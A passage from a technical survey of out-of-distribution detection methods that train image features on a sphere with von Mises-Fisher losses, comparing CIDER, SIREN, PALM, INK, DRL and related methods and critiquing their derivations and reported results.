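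Minimizing $-\log p(y \mid z)$ maximizes the probability of the labels given the features, whereas fitting a distribution to the features would mean maximizing $p(z \mid y)$, as the likelihood term in the Gaussian mixture loss does. Ming and colleagues nevertheless describe minimizing this loss as maximum likelihood estimation, and *HYPO* (2024), which applies a similar loss to generalization under distribution shift, calls it maximum likelihood under the vMF distribution. Because the vMF softmax has only the classification loss, in which $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels, nothing ties $\kappa$ to the actual spread of the features.

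The classification loss does less harm on a sphere than with Gaussians, because the sphere limits how far a feature can move. But it can still pull features past their own prototype. If two prototypes are at right angles, the loss for the first class is lowest at a point 45 degrees from its prototype, on the side away from the second. When the prototypes follow the features, this pushes the classes apart even without a separate loss to do so.

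### CIDER

CIDER, the method of Ming and colleagues, combines this softmax with a second loss that separates the prototypes. The name stands for compactness and dispersion regularized learning. Training and scoring work as follows:

1. Take a batch of 512 images and make two randomly altered versions of each.
2. Run every version through the encoder, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 or a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. A projection head, which is a small two-layer network, reduces the encoder's features to 128 numbers. Divide this vector by its length to get $z$.
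3. Update the prototype of the image's class with $\mu_c \leftarrow \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z$, and rescale it to length one.
4. Compute the compactness loss, which is the vMF softmax loss with $\tau = 0.1$:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}$$

5. Compute the dispersion loss, which is high when prototypes are close together:

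$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)$$

6. Update the encoder and the projection head to reduce $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$, and repeat for 500 passes through the training data.
7. After training, score inputs with the KNN score, using $k = 100$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 300$ for CIFAR-100.

With two classes, the dispersion loss is the cosine between the prototypes divided by $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, it is 5 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0 at 90 degrees and −10 when they point in opposite directions. With more classes, the closest pairs contribute most. A prototype 60 degrees away adds $e^5 \approx 148$ to the inner sum, while one at right angles adds 1. The loss is lowest when all the prototypes are equally far apart, at 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred.

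The prototypes change quickly. Ming and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.95$ worked well for CIFAR-10 and $\alpha = 0.5$ for CIFAR-100. The update runs image by image, so with $\alpha = 0.95$ the latest 14 images of a class have about half the weight in its prototype. A CIFAR-10 batch contains about 100 altered images per class, so the prototype mostly reflects the current batch.

The dispersion loss depends only on the prototypes, which are not trainable parameters, so it can influence the encoder only through the current batch's contribution to them. Ming and colleagues also tried training the prototypes directly by gradient descent. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the moving-average prototypes gave a mean FPR95 of 12.6%, about five percentage points lower than the trained prototypes, with less variation.

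The loss and the score may also apply to different layers. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard procedure, which CIDER follows, computes distances from the features before the projection head. The vMF model describes only the head's output, so even an exact fit there would not determine the distribution of the features that the detector uses.

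### Measured angles

Ming and colleagues used CIFAR-10 test images to measure how well the training had worked. Compactness is the angle between a feature and its class prototype, and dispersion is the angle between two prototypes, both calculated from average cosines. Separability is how much further OOD images are from their nearest prototype than ID images are from theirs. The last column gives its average over five OOD sets.

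| Training loss | Compactness | Dispersion | Separability from CIFAR-100 | Average separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.5° | 67.2° | 7.1° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 22.1° | 75.5° | 23.9° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 21.4° | 87.5° | 31.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER's clusters are hardly tighter than those from supervised contrastive training. The main difference is that its prototypes are 12 degrees further apart, though still about 9 degrees short of the maximum for ten classes.

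Ming and colleagues argue that this helps because OOD features fall between the ID clusters. A simple calculation supports them, assuming that the angle between every pair of prototypes is the same. Increasing that angle from 75.5 to 87.5 degrees moves the midpoint between two prototypes from 38 to 44 degrees away from each, and the point equally far from all ten prototypes from 55 to 68 degrees away. The measured increase in separability, 12.6 degrees, is close to the change for the second point. But the angles between ID classes evidently don't determine where OOD images go, because contrastive training has more than twice the separability of cross-entropy training, although their compactness differs by only 2.4 degrees and their dispersion by 8.3.

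### What each loss contributes

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each of the two losses alone and with both, to separate their effects. The table gives AUROC for each OOD set and classification accuracy, both in percent.

| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | House numbers | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 79.6 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 |
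| Dispersion | 54.8 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 54.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 73.4 | 96.3 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 87.7 | 75.4 |

The dispersion loss is useless alone because it does not pull individual images towards their own prototype. Ming and colleagues conclude that adding it to the compactness loss is key to strong OOD detection. The table only partly supports this. Adding dispersion raised AUROC on three OOD sets and lowered it on the other two, including a drop of more than six points on Places365. The average gain of two points comes entirely from LSUN, without which the average would be 85.7% for compactness alone and 85.5% for both losses.

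The loss on Places365 could be chance, but the 10.6-point gain on LSUN is too large to dismiss. Across three training runs of the full method, the standard deviation of AUROC was 3.9 points on Places365 and 1.8 on LSUN.

CIDER's features also work with scores that don't use the vMF density. On CIFAR-100, their average FPR95 was 46.9% with the KNN score and 44.4% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with 60.2% and 67.2% for supervised contrastive features. These results are therefore evidence for the training loss rather than for the vMF model.

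### SIREN: learned concentrations for object detection

Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, applies vMF training to object detectors, which are networks that locate and label several objects in one image. The method, SIREN, adds a projection head to the features of each detected object and trains with a vMF loss, weighted by 1.5, alongside the usual losses for locating and classifying objects. The sphere has 16 dimensions for the PASCAL-VOC dataset and 64 for the driving dataset BDD100K. Du found that 16 to 64 dimensions worked well, while 8 lost too much information and much larger numbers made training unstable.

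SIREN gives each class its own concentration $\kappa_c$, which starts at 10 and changes by gradient descent. The normalizing constants then differ between classes and no longer cancel:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa_c)\exp(\kappa_c \mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j \mu_j^\top z)}$$

This is still a classification loss, so it adjusts $\kappa_c$ to separate the classes, and the resulting value may not match the spread of class $c$. Training the concentrations to maximize the likelihood of the features would tie them more directly to that spread.

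Learning the concentrations helped only slightly. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID data and MS-COCO images as the OOD data, AUROC was 78.2% with learned values and 77.7% with the best single fixed value, 10.

Du also compared two scores on the same trained networks. The first is the highest class density, $\max_c Z_d(\kappa_c)\exp(\kappa_c \mu_c^\top z)$, which is the appropriate score if the features follow the learned distributions. The second is the KNN score. FPR95, in percent, was:

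| Detector and ID data | OOD data | vMF density | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 75.5 | 64.8 |
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 78.4 | 66.0 |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | MS-COCO | 67.5 | 54.0 |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | OpenImages | 66.3 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 64.7 | 47.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 68.5 | 50.4 |

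The KNN score beat the density score by 11 to 19 points in every comparison. Poorly chosen concentrations could explain this, but when Du estimated them from the trained features instead, the density score did no better, with an FPR95 of 78.6% on MS-COCO and 78.4% on OpenImages. The features probably form useful clusters that don't have the vMF shape. The comparison alone can't establish this, because even a density that fits well may not give the best detector.

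### PALM: several prototypes per class

A single prototype may suit a varied class badly. Photographs of a dog's face and of a dog running across a field could form two clusters, with few images near their average. Lu and colleagues allow for this in their method, PALM, by giving every class six prototypes $p_1^c, \dots, p_6^c$. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\sum_k w_k^c \exp(z^\top p_k^c/\tau)}{\sum_j \sum_k w_k^j \exp(z^\top p_k^j/\tau)}$$

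where the weights $w_k^c$ say how strongly the image belongs to each prototype. PALM calculates them with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which favours nearby prototypes but makes each prototype of a class receive an equal share of that class's images in the batch. Without this constraint, all the images could end up with the same prototype. PALM then keeps only the five largest weights for each image.

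An ordinary mixture uses the same weights for every point. PALM's weights depend on the position of the image's features, so its weighted sum is not a normalized density, even if each cluster has the vMF shape.

A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. It therefore combines CIDER's dispersion with a limit on how far a class can spread. A moving average with $\alpha = 0.999$ updates the prototypes far more slowly than CIDER's does, to keep the assignments consistent.

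On CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 28.0% for PALM with the Mahalanobis score, against 40.9% for their own run of CIDER. Detection was worst with a single prototype and improved as they added more. Removing the loss between prototypes had a smaller effect, raising FPR95 to 33.8%. This difference is uncertain, because three runs of the full method averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. PALM did not improve detection of CIFAR-10 images, whose classes are similar to those of CIFAR-100. It accepted 87.3% of them, compared with 84.9% for CIDER.

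Lu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between CIFAR-100 images and their nearest prototype. With CIDER, some ID images had a similarity close to zero. PALM had significantly fewer images far from all prototypes. PALM's gain therefore seems to come partly from covering unusual members of a class, which a single tight cluster leaves out.

PALM needs little extra computation. Its 600 prototypes for CIFAR-100 add about 1% to the number of parameters, and a pass through the training data took 19.9 seconds, compared with 19.2 for supervised contrastive training. The number of prototypes per class is hard to choose, because the user has to set it in advance and use the same number for every class.

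### INK: a log-sum score

Burapacheep and Li train with the vMF softmax loss alone, without a dispersion loss, but replace the KNN score with one derived from the vMF mixture. Their score, INK (for intrinsic likelihood), is

$$S(z) = \tau \log \sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)$$

If the classes are equally common and follow vMF distributions with $\kappa = 1/\tau$, the density of the features is

$$p(z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa)}{C} \sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)$$

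Taking logarithms gives $S(z) = \tau \log p(z) + \text{constant}$, so the score ranks inputs exactly as the density does. When classes differ in frequency, one multiplies each term of the sum by the frequency of its class.

INK is the energy score with the sign reversed and cosines as logits. This largely answers the objection that an ordinary network can shift all of an input's logits freely, because each cosine is between a unit vector and a fixed prototype. With ten prototypes at right angles to each other and $\tau = 0.1$, a feature on a prototype scores 1.00 and one at right angles to all of them scores 0.23.

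The score is also fast to compute, because it compares an input with the class prototypes instead of all the training features. With the full ImageNet training set, INK took 0.27 microseconds per image and the KNN search took 336. INK also detected OOD images better than CIDER on ImageNet, but this doesn't establish that the score is a log density, which depends on whether the features have a concentration of $1/\tau$.

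### Temperature and concentration

One can check this by calculating how tight a vMF cluster should be. Scott and colleagues give the mean of the distribution, from which the average cosine between a feature and the mean direction is

$$R = \frac{I_{d/2}(\kappa)}{I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)}$$

where $I$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. To go the other way, Du gives the approximation

$$\kappa \approx \frac{R(d-R^2)}{1-R^2}$$

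For $d = 128$, the dimension that CIDER uses, these formulas give the following values:

| Concentration $\kappa$ | Temperature $1/\kappa$ | Average cosine $R$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 86° |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 81° |
| about 600 | 0.0017 | 0.90 | 26° |
| about 890 | 0.0011 | 0.93 | 21° |

The last row corresponds to the compactness that Ming and colleagues measured for CIDER. They trained with a temperature of 0.1, which would mean a concentration of $\kappa = 10$, but the measured angle implies a concentration almost 90 times as high. If ten classes had $\kappa = 10$ and evenly spaced mean directions, even the best classifier would be right only about 30% of the time.

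The mismatch depends strongly on dimension. In SIREN's 16-dimensional space, a concentration of $\kappa = 10$ gives an average cosine $R$ of about 0.49, and reaching 0.9 requires a concentration of only 72. Scott and colleagues, who treat the temperature and the concentration as separate quantities, choose their initial concentrations so that $R$ is 0.4 in every dimension. By the approximation above, those concentrations are about 61 in 128 dimensions and 244 in 512.

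Calculating the loss shows why training produces such tight clusters. Take ten prototypes at right angles and a feature whose cosine is positive for its own prototype and zero for the others:

| Cosine to own prototype | Loss at $\tau = 0.1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.62 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0000001 |

At either temperature, the loss keeps falling as the feature approaches its prototype, so training doesn't stop at the spread that $\kappa = 1/\tau$ would imply. Lowering the temperature also may not give tighter clusters, although the vMF reading suggests it should. At $\tau = 0.05$ the loss is already negligible at a cosine of 0.5, so tightening the clusters further reduces it very little. In practice the temperature needs tuning, and performance is sensitive to it. PALM's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 28.0% at a temperature of 0.1,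 but 49.7% at 0.05 and 52.9% at 0.2.

Raising the concentration to match the average cosine would not make the vMF model fit either. In 128 dimensions, if a vMF distribution has an average cosine of 0.9, the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so nearly all of them lie between 0.86 and 0.94. The CIFAR-100 images that Lu and colleagues found with cosines close to zero would almost never occur under this model.

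The INK score can therefore be read as a log density only under its stated model. Burapacheep and Li also trained at a temperature of 0.1 but scored at 0.05, which they chose using ID images corrupted with noise. By their theorem, the score then corresponds to a concentration of 20, not the 10 assumed in training.

This choice can change which inputs the detector flags. Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.75 to a single prototype, another lies between two classes with a cosine of 0.70 to both, and all other cosines are zero. At $\tau = 0.1$, the scores are 0.75 and 0.77, so the feature between the classes gets the higher score and is treated as more familiar. At $\tau = 0.05$, they are 0.75 and 0.73, and the order reverses. At the concentration that CIDER's measured angles imply, the score would be almost exactly the cosine to the nearest prototype.

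## Fitting a separate concentration for each class

CIDER, PALM and INK use the same concentration for every class. SIREN learns separate ones, but only through a classification loss, which does not tie them to the spread of the features. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' Distributional Representation Learning (DRL) learns a concentration for each class and adds a likelihood term. In principle, this trains the features to follow the vMF mixture. The published results are mixed, and two of the DRL paper's tables contradict each other.

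### Prototype length as concentration

DRL rescales every feature vector $z$ to length one but lets the class prototypes $\mu_k$ have any length. It starts from the function $\exp(-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2\tau)$, which falls with distance from the prototype. On the sphere, $\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = 1 - 2\mu_k^\top z + \|\mu_k\|^2$, and only the middle term depends on $z$. Dividing by the integral over the sphere removes the other two and leaves a vMF distribution:

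$$p(z \mid k) = Z_d(\kappa_k)\exp(\kappa_k \hat\mu_k^\top z), \qquad \kappa_k = \frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\tau}$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the direction of the prototype. With $\tau = 0.1$, a prototype of length 10 has a concentration of 100, and one of length 40 has a concentration of 400.

When each class has its own concentration $\kappa_k$, as in SIREN, the normalizing constant $Z_d(\kappa_k)$ differs between classes and stays in the class probabilities. Without this constant, lengthening a prototype would raise the logit of every feature with a positive cosine to it. When the constant is included, the derivative of the log density with respect to $\kappa$ is $\cos\theta - R(\kappa)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature and the prototype and $R(\kappa)$ is the average cosine to the prototype under a vMF distribution with concentration $\kappa$. A higher concentration therefore raises the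 log density only for features whose cosine to the prototype is above this average.

In *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) had already used this construction to train image networks without labels. They modified DINO, which compares features with 65,536 prototypes. In a test with a small vision transformer, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 69.9% with prototypes of length one, 70.5% with free lengths and no constant, and 70.9% with free lengths and the constant. Images assigned to high-concentration prototypes were also easier to classify. This is modest evidence that separate concentrations are useful, but the experiment did not involve OOD detection.

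### Computing the normalizing constant

The constant contains a modified Bessel function $I_\nu$ of order $\nu = d/2-1$:

$$Z_d(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^\nu}{(2\pi)^{\nu+1} I_\nu(\kappa)}, \qquad \int \exp(\kappa \hat\mu^\top z)\, dz = \frac{(2\pi)^{\nu+1} I_\nu(\kappa)}{\kappa^\nu}$$

The DRL paper defines its constant as the integral on the right and divides by it, but the formula it prints for the constant, in both the main text and the appendix, is the one on the left, which is the reciprocal. This is probably a misprint. The numerical check in the appendix compares only the approximated and exact values of $\log I_\nu$, so it does not show whether the training code used the constant or its reciprocal. With the reciprocal, the derivative would be $\cos\theta + R(\kappa)$, and every feature with a positive cosine would increase the concentration.

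Zhang, Lu and colleagues approximate the Bessel function by the first term of a series for large $\nu$, as Govindarajan and colleagues did. Written in terms of $\kappa$, it is

$$\log I_\nu(\kappa) \approx \sqrt{\nu^2+\kappa^2} + \nu \log\frac{\kappa}{\nu + \sqrt{\nu^2+\kappa^2}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log(\nu^2+\kappa^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

DRL uses 256 features, so $\nu = 127$, and the next term of the series changes the logarithm by less than 0.001 at any concentration. Even with the 16 dimensions that SIREN uses, the change is only about 0.01. The DRL paper drops a minus sign from an exponent in the series, but this affects only the terms that its approximation leaves out.

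The computation has to use logarithms because $I_{127}(400)$ is about $e^{376}$, and 32-bit floats overflow near $e^{88}$. Every step of the formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the prototype lengths directly. *Accurate Computation of the Logarithm of Modified Bessel Functions on GPUs* (2024) offers an alternative for users who need more precision.

### The lower bound and its two steps

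DRL presents its likelihood term as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a mixture when nobody knows which component each point came from. Let $q_k$ be any set of class probabilities for an image. Then

$$\log p(z) = \sum_k q_k \log p(z \mid k) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(k)) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(k \mid z))$$

The last term is never negative, so the first two together are a lower bound on $\log p(z)$, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). EM raises it in two alternating steps:

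- The E-step sets $q_k$ to the current class probabilities $p(k \mid z)$. The last term becomes zero, and the bound equals $\log p(z)$.
- The M-step holds these soft labels fixed and changes the encoder and prototypes to increase $\sum_k q_k \log p(z \mid k)$. If the classes are equally common, the remaining term is constant.

The bound alone would ignore the true labels, so DRL combines it with a classification objective. Training maximizes

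$$\log p(y \mid z) + \beta\, \text{ELBO}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bound. The bound does the same job as the likelihood term in the Gaussian mixture loss.

The value of $\beta$ matters more than Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest. When the soft labels are up to date, the bound has the same gradient as $\log p(z)$. At $\beta = 1$ the objective then acts like the joint likelihood $\log p(z, y)$, which does not favour keeping classes apart. If $\beta$ is above 1, merging two classes can raise the objective. $\beta$ should therefore stay below 1, but they report neither the value they used nor any test of other values.

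### Overlapping batches

In ordinary training, each image passes through the network once per epoch, which is one pass through the training data. A soft label saved from the previous pass would be about 98 updates old on CIFAR, with 50,000 images and batches of 512. DRL avoids this by repeating half of each batch in the next one:

1. Take the half-batch that was new in the previous step and add a half-batch of new images.
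2. Compute the features and the class probabilities of all the images.
3. Apply the classification objective to the whole batch.
4. Apply the bound to the repeated half only, using the soft labels saved in the previous step.
5. Save the class probabilities of the new half as soft labels for the next step.
6. Update the encoder and the prototypes.

The soft labels are now only one update old, but each epoch takes about twice as much computation because each image passes through the network twice.

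A simpler option is to take the soft labels from the current batch and treat them as constants when computing the gradient. The labels would then be fully up to date, and no image would need a second pass. With labelled data, one could also replace the soft label with the true class, as the Gaussian mixture loss does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not compare DRL with either option.

### One update with two classes

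Suppose there are two classes in 256 dimensions, a loose class A with $\kappa = 100$ and a tight class B with $\kappa = 400$. The feature of an image from class A has a cosine of 0.60 with A's prototype and 0.59 with B's. The logarithm of the normalizing integral is 176.4 higher for B than for A, which lowers B's logit by that amount relative to A's.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration $\kappa$ | 100 | 400 |
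| Average cosine $R(\kappa)$ | 0.345 | 0.731 |
| Cosine of this feature | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Logit without the constant | 60 | 236 |
| Logit with the constant | 60 | 59.6 |
| Soft label | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Slope of the bound in $\kappa$ | +0.156 | −0.055 |
| Slope of the classification objective in $\kappa$ | +0.100 | +0.055 |

Without the constant, the network would give B almost all of the probability, but including it makes A slightly more likely than B, because a cosine of 0.59 is low for a class as tightly clustered as B.

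The bound's slope with respect to each class's concentration is $q_k(\cos\theta_k - R(\kappa_k))$. Increasing the bound therefore means raising A's concentration, since the feature is closer than average to A's prototype, and lowering B's. The classification objective would raise both, because a higher concentration for B would make this image less likely under B.

With $\beta = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, one gradient step on this image alone raises A's concentration from 100 to 100.9 and B's from 400 to 400.1. The step also turns A's prototype towards the feature and B's away from it.

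The encoder also receives a gradient. The bound pulls the feature towards A with a strength of 61 and towards B with a strength of 156. The pull towards B is stronger, even though A is the more likely class, because B's density rises more steeply. The classification objective pulls the feature towards A with a strength of 39 and pushes it away from B with a strength of 156. At $\beta = 0.5$ the feature still moves away from B. At $\beta = 1$ the two forces along B's direction cancel, and above 1 the feature of a class A image would move towards B.

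### Whether the bound can grow without limit

The conference abstract by Zhang, Lu and colleagues describes DRL as "provably convergent", and the introduction says the paper proves that the bound is bounded. They argue that because the E-step and M-step never lower the bound, it must be bounded above and converge. This does not follow, since a quantity that never decreases can still grow without limit.

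The log of a probability can't exceed zero, but the log of a density can. At a prototype, the vMF log density is $\kappa + \log Z_d(\kappa)$. For large $\kappa$, the Bessel function is close to $e^\kappa/\sqrt{2\pi\kappa}$, according to R Documentation's *Asymptotic Expansion of Bessel I(x,nu) and K(x,nu) For Large x*. Substituting this gives

$$\log p(\hat\mu_k \mid k) \approx \frac{d-1}{2} \log\frac{\kappa}{2\pi}$$

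With 256 features, every tenfold increase in $\kappa$ eventually adds about 294. The following values use the more accurate series and measure the log density relative to an even spread over the sphere:

| Concentration $\kappa$ | Average cosine $R(\kappa)$ | Relative log density at the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.345 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.881 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 0.987 | 596 |
| 100,000 | 0.9987 | 889 |

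If the features and soft labels were fixed, the M-step would set the concentration so that $R(\kappa)$ equals the average cosine of the class. This concentration is finite unless all the features lie exactly on the prototype. But the encoder can move the features closer to the prototype, which raises the fitted concentration, and this can repeat without limit. Learned variances can cause the same problem in Gaussian training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that EM prevents the features from growing towards infinity or collapsing to the origin, but dividing the features by their length already rules out both.

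The main text refers readers to Appendix B for a derivation of the bound, which instead contains results from repeated training runs. The derivation is standard and easy to supply, but the paper has no proof of an upper limit, and according to its checklist it "does not include theoretical results". The guarantee that the bound never falls also does not cover DRL, because it applies only to exact EM, and DRL takes one gradient step on one batch with an added classification objective.

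The problem can also arise with fixed data. Ng (2020), in *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Mixture of von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, proves that the likelihood of a vMF mixture with two or more components has no upper limit. The likelihood grows without limit when one component is centred on a single data point and its concentration goes to infinity, while the other components cover the rest of the data.

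Ng's remedy is to subtract a penalty $\psi\kappa$ for each component. A linear penalty eventually outgrows a logarithm, so this would also limit the likelihood in DRL, whatever the encoder does. However, Ng's simulations use a $\psi$ of one divided by the number of data points, which would allow concentrations of around three billion for a class of 500 images in CIFAR-100. A penalty of $0.1\kappa$ per image would cap them at about 1,200.

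Weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the trained parameters, may also limit DRL's concentrations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues train with it, and because $\kappa$ is proportional to prototype length, applying it to the prototypes would limit $\kappa$. They do not say whether they apply it to the prototypes, and they do not report the learned concentrations.

### Results on CIFAR

Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, each for 500 epochs. They also trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, using a slowly updated copy of the network to supply the soft labels. The table compares DRL's FPR95, in percent, with PALM's.

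| OOD data | CIFAR-10, DRL | PALM | CIFAR-100, DRL | PALM | CIFAR-100 without labels, DRL | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.91 | 0.34 | 20.15 | 3.29 | 25.11 | 13.86 |
| Places365 | 19.17 | 28.81 | 76.64 | 64.66 | 79.06 | 85.63 |
| LSUN | 12.87 | 1.11 | 16.97 | 9.86 | 36.88 | 21.28 |
| iSUN | 11.92 | 34.07 | 32.57 | 28.71 | 30.66 | 53.43 |
| Textures | 4.92 | 10.48 | 31.97 | 33.56 | 31.59 | 42.62 |
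| Printed average | 11.58 | 14.96 | 35.66 | 28.02 | 40.66 | 43.37 |

On CIFAR-10, DRL has the lowest average of the methods tested. The paper prints this average as 11.58%, but the five figures average 11.36%. The paper emphasizes the 3.4-point gap to PALM, but CIDER came closer, with a printed average of 12.95%. DRL did better than both on three of the five test sets and worse than both on house numbers and LSUN. Average AUROC differed little, at 97.8% for DRL, 97.6% for PALM and 97.3% for CIDER.

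On labelled CIFAR-100, DRL's average FPR95 is 7.6 points higher than PALM's 28.0%, and DRL has the lower FPR95 only on Textures. Its average AUROC is also worse, at 90.1% against 93.8%. PALM's 28.0% may be unusually low, since three runs by its own authors averaged 31.3%. DRL still clearly beats CIDER, which had an FPR95 of 46.9%.

The text nevertheless claims that DRL significantly outperforms existing methods on both datasets. The appendix has a second set of CIFAR-100 results that would support this, with an average FPR95 of 25.66%. Both sets of results are described as averages over five runs, but on each of the five OOD datasets, the appendix FPR95 is exactly 10 points lower and the AUROC exactly 4 points higher. Separate experiments would not differ by the same amount each time, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The paper doesn't show which, so it is unclear whether DRL beats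 PALM on CIFAR-100.

### Harder OOD sets and ImageNet-100

DRL's most interesting result is on OOD sets that resemble CIFAR-100 more closely:

| OOD data | DRL | PALM | KNN on contrastive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Fix | 68.64 | 77.15 | 84.96 |
| ImageNet-Fix | 59.92 | 66.19 | 75.52 |
| ImageNet-Resize | 40.85 | 27.02 | 68.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.12 | 87.25 | 84.12 |
| Average FPR95 | 60.88 | 64.40 | 78.27 |

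PALM did better on ImageNet-Resize, despite the paper's claim that DRL wins across these datasets. On CIFAR-10, DRL accepted 74.1% of the images, while ConjNorm, CIDER and PALM each accepted about 85% or more. DRL's AUROC was 80.9%, five points above the best competitor. It is still a poor detector of these images, but this near-OOD gain is larger than other methods for training features on a sphere have achieved. The result needs an independent repeat because the CIFAR-100 tables conflict.

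For a larger test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The OOD sets were iNaturalist, SUN (scenes), Places365 and Textures. They report that DRL had the best average, but show the results only in a chart.

The description of the experiments also does not specify the detection score. Following the argument for DRL would mean thresholding the mixture density $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p(z \mid k)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Knowing whether the results come from this score would be useful, because in SIREN the vMF density did much worse than the KNN score on the same features.

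### What the ablations test

In the first of the paper's two ablations, both shown as figures, giving all prototypes length one made OOD detection significantly worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of separate concentrations. But fixing the lengths also fixes every concentration at $1/\tau$, which may be a bad value for all classes. Testing a version with one learned concentration shared by all classes would distinguish between these explanations. In SIREN, learning separate concentrations improved AUROC by only half a point over the best shared value.

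In the second ablation, detection was considerably worse without overlapping batches. Overlapping may help because it keeps the soft labels fresher, or because it doubles the number of updates per epoch. The comparison would be fairer if both versions had the same number of updates.

Neither ablation removes the likelihood term. This is the most important omission, because that term distinguishes DRL from a vMF classifier with separate concentrations. Setting $\beta = 0$ would have shown how much of the improvement comes from pushing the features towards the chosen distribution.

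### Later methods

No independent test of DRL seems to have appeared by late 2026. Later methods have mostly found other ways to handle classes that differ in variety. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2025), who include four of DRL's five authors, describe the most direct successor in *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their method replaces the prototypes of each class with a Gaussian distribution over possible prototypes, as if the class had infinitely many. The loss averages over this distribution with an exact formula, so training does not need to sample prototypes. Peng, Lu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in several settings.

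Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, return to a single concentration but let the number of prototypes vary between classes. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the features assigned to it vary more than twice as much as usual for that class. It later removes prototypes that lie too close to another class. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, whereas PALM uses a fixed 600.

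PID had an average FPR95 of 25.3% on the usual five sets, compared with 33.4% for PALM. The comparison did not include DRL. PID's result depends heavily on the splitting threshold. Changing it from 2.0 to 1.9 raised FPR95 to 36.7%, and changing it to 2.1 raised FPR95 to 38.6%, both worse than PALM. PID also accepted 90.0% of CIFAR-10 images, so a flexible number of prototypes did not help with that near-OOD test.

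A shared concentration also remains common outside image classification. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses one $\kappa$ for all classes, so the normalizing constant cancels again.

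## Constraining feature length and spread without choosing a distribution

The Gaussian and vMF methods specify the shape of each class's feature distribution. A looser approach controls only one property of the features, such as their length or their spread within a class. The loss then needs no separate model of each class, and the user can still choose among the usual detection scores after training. Controlling length has brought large gains, mostly on far-OOD images.

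### LogitNorm

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by producing longer logit vectors. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, raises the top probability from 67% to 87% without changing the prediction. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that the logit vectors of OOD images also grow longer during training, which makes the network overconfident on them.

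Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector $f$ by its length before computing the loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

The scaled vector always has length $1/\tau$, so only the direction of the logits affects the loss. The temperature $\tau$ has to be small for the loss to approach zero. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, even the best possible direction would give the correct class a probability of only 24%. Wei and colleagues used $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10.

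At test time the detector uses the original logits, whose lengths now differ between ID and OOD images. The table gives average lengths for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set. FPR95 is averaged over six OOD sets, with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score.

| Training loss | ID logit length | OOD logit length | FPR95 |
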